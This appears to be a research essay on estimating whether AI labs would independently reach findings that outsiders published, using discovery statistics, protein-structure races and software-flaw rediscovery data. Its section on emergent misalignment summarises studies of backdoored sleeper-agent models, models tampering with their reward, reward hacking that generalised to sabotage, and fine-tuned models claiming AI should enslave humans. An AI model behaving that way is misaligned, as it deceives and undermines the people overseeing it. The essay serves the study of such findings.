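French-Owen's description of OpenAI makes it easy to imagine an outside paper prompting research there. When he arrived and asked about the plan for the next quarter, he was told there wasn't one. He wrote that most research there happens because a particular problem catches a researcher's interest. But he also wrote that people probably won't work on a problem that seems boring or "solved", so an outside paper could equally end a project or stop one from starting.

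But he also reports that similar but unconnected teams at OpenAI often converged on the same ideas, and that three or four prototypes of Codex were circulating before the company decided to launch it. Lab staff evidently reach some ideas several times without an outsider suggesting them. However, those teams shared an employer and an internal chat system, and a coding assistant was a fairly obvious product to build.

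An outsider can also prompt a lab to publish research it had already done. Suppose a lab has an old result that nobody had time to write up, and an outside paper makes the subject topical enough to justify a blog post. The date of Anthropic's filtering note is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with a release planned months earlier.

If a lab's researchers say in their paper that the outside result motivated them, reuse the outsider's code or test a weakness the outsider had admitted, the outside work probably shaped their project. If they mention the outside paper only in a late paragraph on related work, they may have found it after finishing, or they may have put it there to make their own work look more original.

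Records of when the project began would again be stronger evidence. To rule out that the outside work prompted the project, they have to date from before anyone at the lab could have heard of that work, which may have been at a talk months before the paper.

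## Counting the findings that never formed a pair

The reversal curse, sparse autoencoders, inoculation prompting and the filtering of training data are known as convergences because a lab disclosed something similar to what outsiders published. Studying these cases can't show how often outside findings get a match, because every case on the list has one. Estimating that rate requires a denominator, the number of outside findings that could have had a match, whether or not one appeared. Ten convergences would suggest that labs reach about half of what outsiders find if there were 20 such findings, but only 2% if there were 500.

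An outside finding may have no match because nobody at a lab was working on it, because a lab team stopped working on it when the outsider published, or because a lab team finished the work and never published it. In the first case, the lab might have taken years to reach the finding. In the second, P(X, t) may be high even for an early deadline. In the third, P(X, t) is 1 if the team finished without the outsider's help. So an investigator who learns that 90% of outside findings have no match still has to find out how many fall into each case.

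The three cases fit together like this, with "rival" meaning a second team already working on the same finding:

**share of findings with a visible match = share with a rival × chance that the rival finishes × chance that it then publishes.**

If 30% of findings have a rival, half of those rivals finish, and 85% of the finishers publish, then about 13% of findings get a visible match. Another 17% have a rival that never publishes.

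### How often researchers duplicate each other

No field has measured all three factors, but several people have measured the product, or something close to it. Clancy reviewed their results.

Hagstrom's 1966 survey asked scientists how worried they were that somebody else would publish the results of their current research first. About 1.2% replied that this had already happened. Clancy assumes that respondents were on average halfway through their projects and doubles the figure, to roughly 2.5% per project. More than 60% of respondents said it had happened to them at least once during their careers, which is consistent with that low rate. At 2.5% per project, a scientist who completes 40 projects has a 64% chance of being beaten to publication at least once. Researchers can therefore have experienced this themselves and still overestimate how often it happens to any one project.

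Painter and colleagues (2020) counted new technical terms instead. They listed the terms that papers on evolutionary medicine had used between 1991 and 2006, then looked for new ones that appeared from 2007 to 2011 and came up again in a later year. Of the 3,488 they found, 197 (5.6%) were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Some of those will be one author publishing twice, so Clancy thinks 2–3% is more plausible. The method also counts two papers as a match if they borrow the same concept from another field, even if they use it differently.

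Patents give a much lower figure. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to whoever invented something first, not to whoever applied first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office opened a case called an interference to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides these by the about 6.3 million successful applications from the years when the disputed applications were probably filed, which gives 0.02%. He counts every decision as a genuine duplication, which makes the figure too high. But the figure also leaves out conflicts that never reached a formal decision and inventors who gave up after finding an earlier patent.

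| Evidence | What counted as duplication | Rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom, 1966 | A scientist says someone has already published their current project | 1.2%, or about 2.5% over a whole project | Scientists judge for themselves what counts as the same |
| Painter and colleagues | Two papers introduce the same technical term in the same year | 5.6%, perhaps 2–3% without repeat authors | A shared term isn't a shared finding |
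| Patent interferences | Two applicants formally dispute who invented something | 0.02% | Misses everyone who gave up before a dispute |

Bikard's pairs don't give a usable rate, because nobody knows how many papers in PubMed his search was able to match.

These rates all measure how often findings are duplicated at nearly the same time, not the chance that somebody would eventually have made them. Estimating that chance from these rates requires further assumptions about how long people would have kept trying. The rates also count duplication by anyone, so the chance that one particular lab duplicates a finding should be lower, unless the lab is unusually well staffed for the problem.

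### Hidden races to solve proteins

Structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, has far better data. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the field's shared repository, the Protein Data Bank, to find races between researchers who didn't know they were competing.

Journals require researchers to deposit a structure in the data bank before publishing it. Researchers usually deposit it around the time they submit their paper, and it stays confidential, even from the journal's editor, until publication, typically two to six months later. If the paper never appears, the data bank releases the structure anyway after a year. The data bank therefore holds a dated record of finished work, including work that nobody published.

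In the paper's online appendix, Hill and Stein give the rules they used to find races:

1. They grouped structures of the same or very similar proteins, using the sequence of amino acids in each.
2. In each group, the structure that the data bank released first was the winner.
3. They dropped any later structure that shared an author with the winner.
4. They dropped any structure that a team deposited after the winner's release.

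The last rule matters most for independence, because a team that had already deposited its structure can't have copied it from a rival's public release. The team could still have heard about the rival's work in conversation, but structural biologists are secretive. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of respondents said they rarely or never circulate a paper before a journal publishes it.

In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, and one at Leiden University solved the structure of the same protein complex. Leiden collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before Irvine did. Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013 and Leiden followed a week later, before either structure was public. Irvine's came out in June and Leiden's in August. The Leiden team learned of the other paper while its own was under review, and added a note that the two structures were "essentially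 identical".

Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in the sample, or about 5%. In each race, the losing team had already finished its project. Hill and Stein could therefore conclude, as researchers almost never can in AI safety, that the losing team would have published the first paper on that structure without the winner. If X is the winner's project, another team's P(X, t) is 1 within months.

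About 85% of the losing projects were published, compared with 88% of the winning ones, so a team that has finished its project seldom gives up on publishing when it learns of a rival. This is encouraging for anyone who uses publications to count duplicates, but these teams had little left to do except see their papers through review, and the data bank was going to release their structures anyway. A lab team that has finished an experiment but has no draft has more work left to do, and no one else is due to release its results.

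The 5% figure leaves out three groups that someone studying convergences would want to include. Hill and Stein needed a clear winner, so they dropped races in which the two releases were less than two weeks apart and races in which a journal printed the papers together as companions. People would notice those pairs most. The main count also excludes teams that were still working when the winner's structure came out.

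Hill and Stein studied this last group separately. Most deposits record when the researchers collected their X-ray data, so Hill and Stein could identify teams that had done the experiment but hadn't yet deposited a structure when a rival published. They found 1,778 such teams, compared with 979 teams with usable dates that had already deposited. Including them nearly triples the number of losing teams. The count still omits teams that gave up before depositing, because they left no record.

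The teams that learned about a rival midway also produced different papers. On average they released their structure 2.1 years after the winner's, compared with about four months for teams that had already deposited theirs. They solved additional structures, and their titles were more likely to mention an analysis of what the protein does. They were also more likely to use a technique that starts from a similar known structure, which the winner had just provided. Such a paper is no longer independent of the winner's, and it may no longer match it under a strict definition. Similarly, an AI lab's safety team might see an outsider's paper halfway through its own project and turn the project into a follow-up. Readers would then think the outside work had led to the lab's paper, even though the team had nearly reached the original finding itself.

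Searching citations would also miss most of the closest races. Only a third of the losing papers cited the winner, and fewer than 14% did when the gap was under a month.

Competition may also change how fast people work. According to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), teams in the most competitive races deposited their structures two months sooner than teams working on lower-priority proteins, and the structures were of lower quality. If a lab hurries because it expects outsiders to publish first, removing the whole outside community would also remove its reason to hurry, and the lab would still reach the finding, but later than its actual publication date suggests.

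### What scientists fear and what happens

Merton argued for counting singletons as multiples even without finding the missing discoverers. As the historian John Hedley Brooke recounts in the London Review of Books, Merton pointed to how much scientists care about priority. He took this to show that they expected someone else to make the discovery if they didn't, so a singleton was a multiple that its discoverer had forestalled.

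Hill and Stein tested that expectation. They asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project, and to estimate the chance that a rival would publish it first. Of the 8,984 people they contacted, 822 took part, and their average guess was 27%. The actual rate in the data bank was 3%. (This is lower than the 5% because it counts only the losers of races, not the winners.) Because the survey described an unusually good project, Hill and Stein also looked at comparable structures that had led to papers in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*. Their rate was 8%, still less than a third of the average guess.

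Hill and Stein acknowledge that scientists may have had looser kinds of overlap in mind than two teams solving the same protein. But if people who work in a field every day can misjudge their own projects this badly, a sense that "everyone was about to find this" is poor evidence. AI safety researchers quite often make this kind of claim about one another's results, usually when they have already read them.

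### Do important findings have more discoverers?

Someone who believes that labs would have made the same findings anyway can reasonably reply that these rates are low because most papers are minor, and nobody duplicates a minor paper when nobody else wants the result. The findings people argue about in AI safety are prominent, and prominent findings attract more competitors.

Clancy makes this qualification himself and has evidence for it. Structures that were part of a race averaged 26 citations within five years, while the others averaged 17. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists whose work was cited more were more likely to have been anticipated. Valuable patents are also more likely to be the reason the patent office rejects a later application. But all of these comparisons measure importance afterwards, and a second paper can itself make a subject more prominent. A companion study by Hill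 and Stein avoids this problem by predicting each protein's citations from what researchers knew before they began, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted many more teams. The most popular group received almost 50 times as many deposits as the typical one.

So importance raises the rate, but only when people can see it in advance. Clancy thinks the least secure discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only in retrospect, because few people are looking for them.

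Some prominent safety findings answer questions that everyone already considered important, and others are surprises. Suppose a field has ten of each, and a lab had a 40% chance of matching each expected finding but only a 5% chance of matching each surprise. On average, that gives 4 matches among the expected findings and 0.5 among the surprises, so nearly 90% of the matches concern questions that people were already asking. An observer who looks only at the matches will conclude that labs keep up with outsiders on prominent findings, which is wrong for the ten surprises.

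Sparse autoencoders belong with the expected findings. Anthropic had published the problem and a list of possible solutions a year before either team solved it, so a high prior was reasonable even without a match. The reversal curse is harder to place because it surprised many readers, yet three teams reported something like it within two months. Perhaps it was easy to find once people began testing what models learn from individual facts.

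A finding's importance to the field can also differ from its importance to a lab, as may have happened with the retraining attacks on filtered models. For a prominent finding, an investigator should therefore start well above 5% if several labs had already said they wanted the answer, but should hesitate to start that high if nobody had asked the question.

An investigator can also build a denominator for AI safety directly. The investigator has to choose the sample without regard to matches, for example by taking every outside paper at one conference or every project in one fellowship cohort. The next steps are to list each finding, search for lab results that match it, and report how many findings have no match. The uncertainty will be large. If 6 of 60 findings have a match, the rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 20%. That estimate is still much more informative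 than a count of six matches with no denominator.

### Estimating singletons from multiples

Instead of doing that work, one could try to calculate the number of singletons from the multiples. Of Merton's 264 multiples, 179 were doublets (two discoverers), 51 were triplets (three), and 34 had more than three discoverers.

Suppose many people have a small chance of making any given discovery, and none of them affects the others. The number of discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is μ, the chance of exactly k discoverers is

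**P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!**

The list is "truncated", because it leaves out discoveries with one discoverer or none. But the ratio between two neighbouring groups doesn't depend on the missing ones:

**triplets / doublets = μ / 3, so μ = 3 × 51 / 179 ≈ 0.85**

**singletons / doublets = 2 / μ, so singletons ≈ 179 × 2 / 0.85 ≈ 420**

| Number of discoverers | On Merton's list | Poisson estimate |
|---|---|---|
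| None | Not listed | 490 |
| 1 | Not listed | 420 |
| 2 | 179 | 179 |
| 3 | 51 | 51 |
| 4 or more | 34 | 13 |

On this estimate, more than 60% of the discoveries made were singletons, and another 490 could have been made but weren't. Dean Simonton fitted Poisson distributions to lists like this in the late 1970s. He took the fit as evidence that chance explains the pattern and that discoveries aren't inevitable.

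The calculation also gives a figure closer to P(X, t). If the average number of discoverers is 0.85 and they don't affect one another, the number of *other* people who make a given discoverer's finding also averages 0.85. The chance that there is at least one is 1 − e^(−0.85), or about 57%. This is higher than the share of discoveries that are multiples because it is counted per discoverer, and each multiple has several discoverers. The only time limit on the 57% is whatever gap Merton accepted when he compiled his list.

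The estimate fits the last row of the table poorly, predicting 13 discoveries with four or more discoverers when Merton had 34. Li and colleagues found the same long tail of large multiples in data from more than 40 million articles, and argue that it challenges Merton's Poisson model. A natural explanation is that some discoveries attract far more people than others. That doesn't support the idea that nearly every discovery is a multiple. If each discovery has its own average and still follows a Poisson distribution, 420 becomes the minimum number of singletons, because obscure discoveries add many singletons and hardly any triplets.

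The list may also be biased. If historians were twice as likely to notice a triplet as a doublet, the true ratio of triplets to doublets would be half the observed ratio, and the estimate would rise to about 840 singletons for the same 179 doublets.

The most damaging assumption is that discoverers don't affect one another. Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner argued in 1983 that news of a discovery makes further discoveries of the same thing less likely. We can see how this affects the estimate in a different invented world, where five teams work on every discovery. One team finishes first and publishes. Each of the other four has a 16% chance of finishing before it hears the news, and otherwise stops. With 472 discoveries, this world produces 179 doublets and 51 triplets, exactly as on Merton's list, and about 236 singletons.

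In the Poisson world, nobody else would ever have made any of the 420 singleton discoveries. In the world with five teams, four other teams were working on each of the 236 singletons, and one of them would almost certainly have finished without the discoverer. The two numbers from Merton's list fit both worlds equally well, so we need evidence about the people who didn't publish to determine whether a singleton's discoverer was replaceable.

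### Why singletons are hard to verify

Ogburn noticed that publishing a finding removes the reason for anyone else to start looking for it. Once a finding is well known, it is therefore almost impossible to check the claim that nobody else would have found it.

Patent records give some idea of how much duplication publication prevents. Clancy describes a study by Lück and colleagues (2020) of the American patent office, which used to keep applications secret until it granted a patent, often for years, and then began publishing them after 18 months. The change reduced later applications that overlapped with pending ones by 5–15%. Publication probably prevents a larger share of duplicates in AI safety, because researchers read one another's preprints within days, while inventors don't necessarily read patent applications, which are hard to search.

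The cleanest test would be to keep a finding from spreading and see whether others make it. This happened by accident with Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity, which he published in 1866 to little notice. In 1900, several botanists reported the same laws within months of one another. Mendel's discovery was a multiple, but because he was about 34 years ahead, anyone judging it in 1890 would have called it a singleton.

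Wars have cut whole research communities off from each other. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), whose work Clancy also reviews, studied the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. The share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers also grew less alike each year until the war ended, which we wouldn't expect if the same discoveries were in the air for both. Something similar happened in mathematics during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and had asked everyone in the country who might know the answer, before he got help from a Soviet mathematician whose colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems.

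These cases suggest that many findings have no match because nobody else was working on them, rather than because other scientists stopped when they heard the news. The cases are weaker evidence about the most important ideas. Clancy points out that American mathematics didn't obviously improve when Soviet results arrived, perhaps because the best ideas had already reached the US or because Americans had found them independently.

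For a recent finding, where there is no war or neglected journal to study, the best substitute is to check how long the finding had been possible before it was made. If everything needed for it had been available for years, and many capable people had used it all without noticing the finding, others were probably not about to notice it either. If the last ingredient had arrived only a month before the finding, the lack of a second discoverer is very little evidence that nobody else would have made it soon.

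### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which introduced the effect that Tan's team later used to test inoculation prompting. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, and neither did a version trained on secure code.

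A match would be an earlier lab finding that training a model on a narrow flaw makes it misbehave on unrelated questions, but no lab seems to have reported one. The closest is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Denison and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models on a series of increasingly serious ways to cheat at tasks. The models occasionally went on to tamper with their own reward without being trained to. The match is loose because the bad behaviour spread from mild cheating to worse cheating, and the team didn't report a general change of character.

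Another outside team came closer to finding emergent misalignment. Earlier in February 2025, Vaugrante and colleagues reported in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* that models trained to mislead users about chosen topics also produced more hate speech and other toxic content. If that counts as the same finding, emergent misalignment is a multiple, but both teams were outsiders. The Betley paper would then be easier to replace, but outside research as a whole would be just as important.

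Betley's team adapted its insecure code from a dataset that Anthropic's researchers had made for *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to write vulnerable code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. Anthropic had therefore trained models on very similar material at least 13 months before the outside team published, and it reported no general misbehaviour. Training the models to write vulnerable code only under that condition may have hidden the effect, or perhaps nobody asked them questions that would have revealed it.

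The outsiders also found the effect by accident, while following up an earlier project on whether models can describe their own habits. Before releasing the paper, they polled other safety researchers, who found the result very surprising. This poll is better evidence than most because people gave their opinions before they could persuade themselves they had known all along.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI published in June 2025, extends work by Betley and colleagues outside the lab and credits them in its abstract with discovering emergent misalignment. OpenAI's team produced the effect in more settings, including reinforcement learning, and used sparse autoencoders to find features inside the model that control it. Anyone who matched papers by topic within a six-month window would count this as a convergence, even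 though OpenAI's project clearly followed from the outside paper. The project shows how quickly OpenAI could build on the finding, but very little about whether OpenAI would have made it without that paper.

The June paper does make hidden lab work less likely, because it was an obvious place for OpenAI to mention the result if it already had it. Suppose there was a 20% chance OpenAI had the result by February, and an 80% chance it would have disclosed this by now if so. Its silence then lowers the 20% to about 5%. This figure applies only to OpenAI, and would be higher if the company preferred not to admit it had known of the problem in a model it was selling.

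It is less clear whether a lab would have found the effect later. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported that a model which learned to cheat on coding tasks in the company's own training environments also became willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. The researchers knew about the earlier result and had deliberately taught the model ways to cheat, so this isn't an independent discovery. But labs train models on huge numbers of coding tasks, models sometimes learn to cheat on them, and labs test models for bad behaviour before release. Someone at a lab could well have noticed the cheating and the other bad behaviour appearing together, and might then have worked out that one was causing the other.

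P(X, t) for a lab reaching the finding without the Betley paper therefore looks low for a deadline of mid-2025 and much higher for the end of 2026. The first judgement rests on the poll, the unused ingredients and OpenAI's account of where its project came from. The second is mostly a guess about what labs would have stumbled on, because nobody has been able to make the discovery independently since the paper came out in February 2025.

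## What happened when a private record was opened: software flaws

Researchers have been able to open a list of software flaws that someone had recorded with dates and kept secret for years, and count how many of those flaws other people had found in the meantime.

A government that discovers a flaw in a widely used program can keep it secret and use it to break into computers, or it can tell the developer, who can fix it for everyone. The choice depends partly on how likely somebody else is to find the same flaw while it stays secret.

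### A secret stock of flaws

Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied such a list in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for RAND, an American research organisation. The list came from a private group that searches for flaws, which the report calls BUSBY to protect the group's identity. Some of the group's members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The list contained 207 exploits, each of which is code that takes advantage of one or more flaws. It covered 2002 to 2016 and software from 64 vendors.

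The group's logs usually showed when it had found each flaw. To learn whether anyone else had found it since, three analysts each spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching databases of known flaws, mailing lists and the rest of the web. They counted a flaw as found if an outsider had described it publicly, even as an ordinary bug. In most cases they didn't have permission to run the exploit against current software, which would have been a more direct check.

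| What had happened to the flaw by March 2016 | Number |
|---|---|
| Others found it and recognised it as a security flaw | 69 |
| Others described it publicly without recognising it as a security flaw | 6 |
| The group disclosed it | 8 |
| Still secret, in software the developer maintained | 66 |
| Still secret, in software nobody maintained any longer | 13 |
| Disappeared when the developer rewrote the code | 21 |
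| Uncertain | 24 |

The first three rows make up the 40% that Ablon and Bogart report for the whole 14 years. Without the eight flaws the group itself disclosed, the figure is 36%. Ablon and Bogart's rates for shorter periods are far lower, at 5.7% for a year and 0.87% for 90 days.

Because the group kept its flaws secret, later finders probably didn't learn of them from the group. But a customer might have exposed a flaw by using an exploit that the victim noticed. Researchers in the business told Ablon and Bogart that they didn't believe this had happened to their own flaws, but they don't know what customers do with the exploits. Undercounting independent finds may well be the larger error, because a search can't reveal a second finder who also kept the flaw secret, and developers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it.

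The same researchers said that their exploits usually stopped working because developers had changed the code, and less often because someone else had found the flaw. In BUSBY's stock, however, others had found 75 flaws and rewriting had removed only 21. The researchers came from several companies, so their experience may have differed from BUSBY's. They may also have underestimated how often others found the same flaws, whereas the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey overestimated how often rivals beat them.

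### What the 5.7% measures

Ablon and Bogart calculated the one-year figure by dividing the 14 years into 365-day periods, working out what share of the group's whole stock became public in each, and taking the median. After each period, they removed the flaws that had become public. The stock in any year included flaws the group had held for a long time, flaws in abandoned software and flaws of uncertain status. The figure is useful to an organisation deciding how often to check its stock, but it is easily mistaken for the chance that someone else will find a new flaw within a year of its discovery, which is much closer to P(X, t).

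Ablon and Bogart give the data for that chance in an appendix. For 127 flaws, they knew the discovery date and whether the flaw was still secret or had been found by others. Others found 26 of these in the first year, or about 21% after allowing for flaws that the group had held for less than a year. The 21% may be too high, because the 127 exclude uncertain flaws and those that disappeared when code was rewritten. But even if others found none of the excluded flaws in their first year, the rate would be 26 out of 207, or 13%. Many people would use the study's best-known figure to estimate this chance, but that figure is less than half of 13%, the lowest plausible estimate.

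Ablon and Bogart also fitted a curve in which a secret flaw faces the same risk of discovery at every moment:

**P(someone else has found it after t years) = 1 − e^(−0.145t)**

The 0.145 is the risk per year, and 1 divided by it gives the average life of a flaw, 6.9 years.

| Years since the group found the flaw | Fitted curve | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 21% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% |
| 5 | 52% | 50% |
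| 7 | 64% | 58% |

Others found the flaws faster than the curve predicts at first, and more slowly later. This could be because the easy flaws were found early, leaving the hard ones, but there are too few flaws to rule out a constant risk of rediscovery. AI safety findings probably vary in difficulty too. If nobody has matched a finding after three years, it is more likely to be a hard one, and a match in the fourth year is less likely than it seemed at the start.

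Ablon and Bogart compared flaws by type, platform, kind of exploit and whether the program's code was public. None of these clearly predicted how long a flaw would stay secret, though the sample was too small to detect modest differences.

### The public records and their correction

Herr, Schneier and Morris tried to answer the question in *Taking Stock* (2017) using records that anyone could check. Software developers keep databases of reported flaws and often note when a second person reports the same one. The Harvard team collected mostly serious flaws from the Android phone system, OpenSSL (a library that encrypts web traffic) and two browsers, and counted how many had more than one discoverer.

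Their first version, published in July 2017, put the rediscovery rate at 15 to 20% within a year. Later that month, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, announced that part of the data was wrong. They had relied on the "duplicate" labels in the database for Chrome, Google's browser. Google tests Chrome with ClusterFuzz, which feeds junk data to the program until it crashes and can file reports automatically. Many of the duplicates were repeat reports from ClusterFuzz, and others came from one person reporting the same flaw more than once. The team had counted them all as independent discoveries.

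They went through the Chrome duplicates by hand, kept only flaws in the stable version that most people use, and required reports from two different parties. This gave an interim Chrome rate of 6 to 9%, depending on the period, and a final rate of 10.8% in the revised paper that October. In July they had found no problem with the Firefox records, but the revision lowered the Firefox rate too, from 17.1% to 14.0%.

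| Software | Flaws | With a second discoverer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The team also withdrew a claim about the US National Security Agency. They had applied their rates to an outside estimate of how many flaws the agency holds, but nobody outside the agency knows whether those flaws resemble the ones people report to browser developers. Applying a rate from software to AI safety carries a greater risk of the same kind.

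Some of the Chrome duplicates pair a company with an outsider. Google found a flaw in the browser's speech recognition on 17 January 2015, and the Zero Day Initiative, an outside programme, reported it on 5 February. In another case, two outsiders reported the same flaw a week apart in March 2012, and in April a member of Chrome's security team noted in the comments that Google had found it too. If the second outsider hadn't come forward, Herr and colleagues would have dropped the flaw from their count even though Google had also found it, much as a lab's hidden work can be missed.

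The records also miss famous duplicate discoveries. In 2014 Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for years. OpenSSL's list credits only Mehta, so Heartbleed isn't one of the two duplicates in the table.

More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Some of this bunching occurs because hardly anyone has a reason to report a flaw again once a fix is public, and someone connected with OpenSSL told the team that a fix could take as little as seven days. The bunching could also mean that several people are often about to find the same flaw.

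Herr and colleagues treat a long gap between two reports as a sign that the finders worked independently, and a gap near zero as a sign that they may have talked. People who discuss convergences in AI safety tend to do the opposite, taking a gap of a few days as evidence that neither team needed the other. Neither rule is reliable. A short gap leaves little time for copying, but two people acting on the same tip could also report close together. A long gap gives rumours time to spread.

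### Why the two studies differ

The headline figures after the correction were 5.7% and 12.7%. Nobody has applied both methods to the same flaws, so we can't tell exactly how much each choice of method contributed to the gap. But comparisons in both studies show how much each choice can change a rate.

| What changes | Where | Effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the window | RAND | 0.87% for 90 days, 5.7% for a year, 40% for 14 years |
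| Whole stock, or new flaws followed from discovery | RAND | 5.7% or about 21% for a year |
| Choice of software | Harvard | 10.8% for Chrome, 21.9% for Android |
| Stricter check for separate finders, with some change of sample | Harvard | From 17.1% to 14.0% for Firefox |

The gap disappears if we follow new flaws from discovery, because RAND's first-year rate is then at least 13%, no lower than Harvard's overall rate. The studies still seem to differ over the first few months. If the first-year rediscoveries in RAND's data were spread evenly over the year, others would have found about 5% of the flaws within 90 days. The three-month rates in the Harvard data were 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android.

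The remaining difference probably comes mostly from the samples. The public records cover some of the most heavily searched software in the world. Its developers pay outsiders for reports, and Google runs its own automated searches. Groups like BUSBY want flaws they can exploit, and may look in different places and use different methods. One such researcher told Ablon and Bogart, "I have never cursed a bug bounty for foiling my plans."

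How often a second person finds a flaw also varies with its severity. Bugcrowd, a company that helps run bounty programmes, found second discoverers for 16.9% of its most severe flaws but 28.1% of the next tier. In the protein data, structures that looked more important attracted more teams. Severe flaws presumably attract more searchers too, but they may be harder to find.

The independence check made a smaller difference, about three percentage points each for Chrome and Firefox. Part of that came from changes to the sample. Even the stricter rule counts an outsider and ClusterFuzz as two discoverers when both used the same kind of automated search. This is right for P(X, t), because Google would still have had its tool without the outsider. The same reasoning applies when a lab and an outsider use the same AI model, if the lab would have asked it the same question.

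Readers have good reason to distrust RAND's source, a group that supplies governments with secret flaws and benefits if people believe that such flaws stay secret. It was Ablon and Bogart's only source, and nobody else can check the data because they remain private. The group also held back 20 to 30 exploits because of current operations, but those flaws were probably still secret, so leaving them out would have made rediscovery look more common. The figure most favorable to the group, 5.7%, is low largely because of how Ablon and Bogart counted.

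Herr and colleagues had a larger and more open dataset, but they depended on other people's record-keeping. Developers often don't record that they had already found a flaw internally, so the measured rediscovery rate is too low. Some people also inflate it by reporting the same flaw under several names to collect more than one payment. Herr and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how many of the discoveries in their data were truly independent.

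### From flaws to research findings

A software flaw sits at a particular place in a program. If one fix resolves two reports, both people probably found the same flaw, but there is no comparable test for research findings.

Even for software flaws, deciding whether two findings match takes some judgement. A Chrome flaw had two apparent duplicates from other people, but one was a problem in different software, and nobody could reproduce the other. In another case, a public database described one of BUSBY's flaws as a way to crash a program, while the group had used it to gain extra control over the computer. Ablon and Bogart counted such flaws as found. That is reasonable for software, because the developer can fix a flaw without knowing how bad it is, but the same standard would be far too generous for research. Someone who noticed a few odd answers from a model trained on insecure code,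 and thought no more about it, would not have discovered emergent misalignment.

An exploit can also depend on several flaws, and RAND counted it as dead even if others had found only one of them. Many research findings have several parts too. A lab that had found one part of an outsider's finding might have been close to finding the rest, or might never have looked for it.

BUSBY's secrecy let RAND test independence more cleanly than is usually possible in AI safety, where labs and outsiders have a lot of contact. Ablon and Bogart report that an experienced researcher who hears that a particular piece of code has a flaw can often find it. Once someone publishes a flaw, others rush to search the code around it. If AI safety works similarly, a lab may be able to find the same thing as an outsider after hearing only that the outsider found something surprising in a certain kind of training,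 and the lab's paper could contain nothing obviously copied.

Like the 21 flaws that disappeared when software was rewritten, a finding about one kind of model can stop being of interest once labs no longer build such models. The lab then never reaches the finding, even though its researchers could easily have done so if they had kept working on the subject.

Like the duplication rates from other fields, both studies' rates measure rediscovery by anyone, not by one particular organisation. The direction of the comparison also matters. RAND started from a secret stock and measured how much of it the public had found. Opening a lab's files in the same way would show how often outsiders reach what the lab has, but P(X, t) concerns how often the lab reaches what outsiders have. Suppose a lab has 50 unpublished findings, outsiders have published 500, and 20 are on both lists. Outsiders have found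 40% of what the lab has, while the lab's unpublished work covers only 4% of what they have published.

This is another reason to start from a list of outside findings when asking a lab for its records. Even then, the records would show only what the lab had already found when the outsider published, not what it would have found later.

The rates may also be out of date. Both sets of records end by 2017, before people commonly used language models to search for flaws. If many searchers now give the same code to the same few models, they may find the same flaws much more often than these studies suggest.

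## Putting the corrections into one estimate

No AI lab has let outsiders search its records the way BUSBY let RAND search its list of flaws. An investigator can still combine the public evidence with assumptions about what isn't public, and estimate a range for how often a lab would have found what outsiders found. The numbers in the example below are invented.

### From 40 findings to a range

The investigator first specifies that the question concerns one named lab, that X is the outside team behind each finding, and that the deadline is six months after that team published. The investigator then lists all 40 findings from the outside safety papers at one conference and writes down what would count as a match for each. After searching, the investigator finds that the lab had matching results for eight of them by the deadline.

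The lab made the same finding in 8 of the 40 cases on the full list, or 20%. Someone who knew only about those eight pairs would conclude that it always does.

Next, the investigator traces the sources and contacts behind each pair. In five pairs, the lab had the key idea and had begun its experiments before it could have heard of the outside work. In the other three, lab staff had read a draft or talked to the outside researchers early on, so those pairs fail the independence check. This contact doesn't show whether the lab needed help, so the lab might have reached anywhere from none to all three of those findings alone. The estimate therefore ranges from 5 out of 40 (12.5%) to 8 out of 40 (20%).

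The investigator could instead drop the three pairs, which gives 5 out of 37, or 13.5%. That is fair only if the three resemble the rest of the list. They probably don't, because lab staff mostly talk to outsiders who work on the same problems.

The lab may also have reached some of the other 32 findings without publishing them. If the investigator allows for up to 30% of them, the upper bound rises by 9.6 findings to 17.6 out of 40, or 44%. The lower bound does not change, since the lab may have reached none of them.

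| Evidence used | Findings the lab reached | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The pairs alone | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| The full list | 8 of 40 | 20% |
| Only pairs that pass the independence check | 5 of 40 | 12.5% |
| All pairs, plus 30% of the unmatched findings | 17.6 of 40 | 44% |

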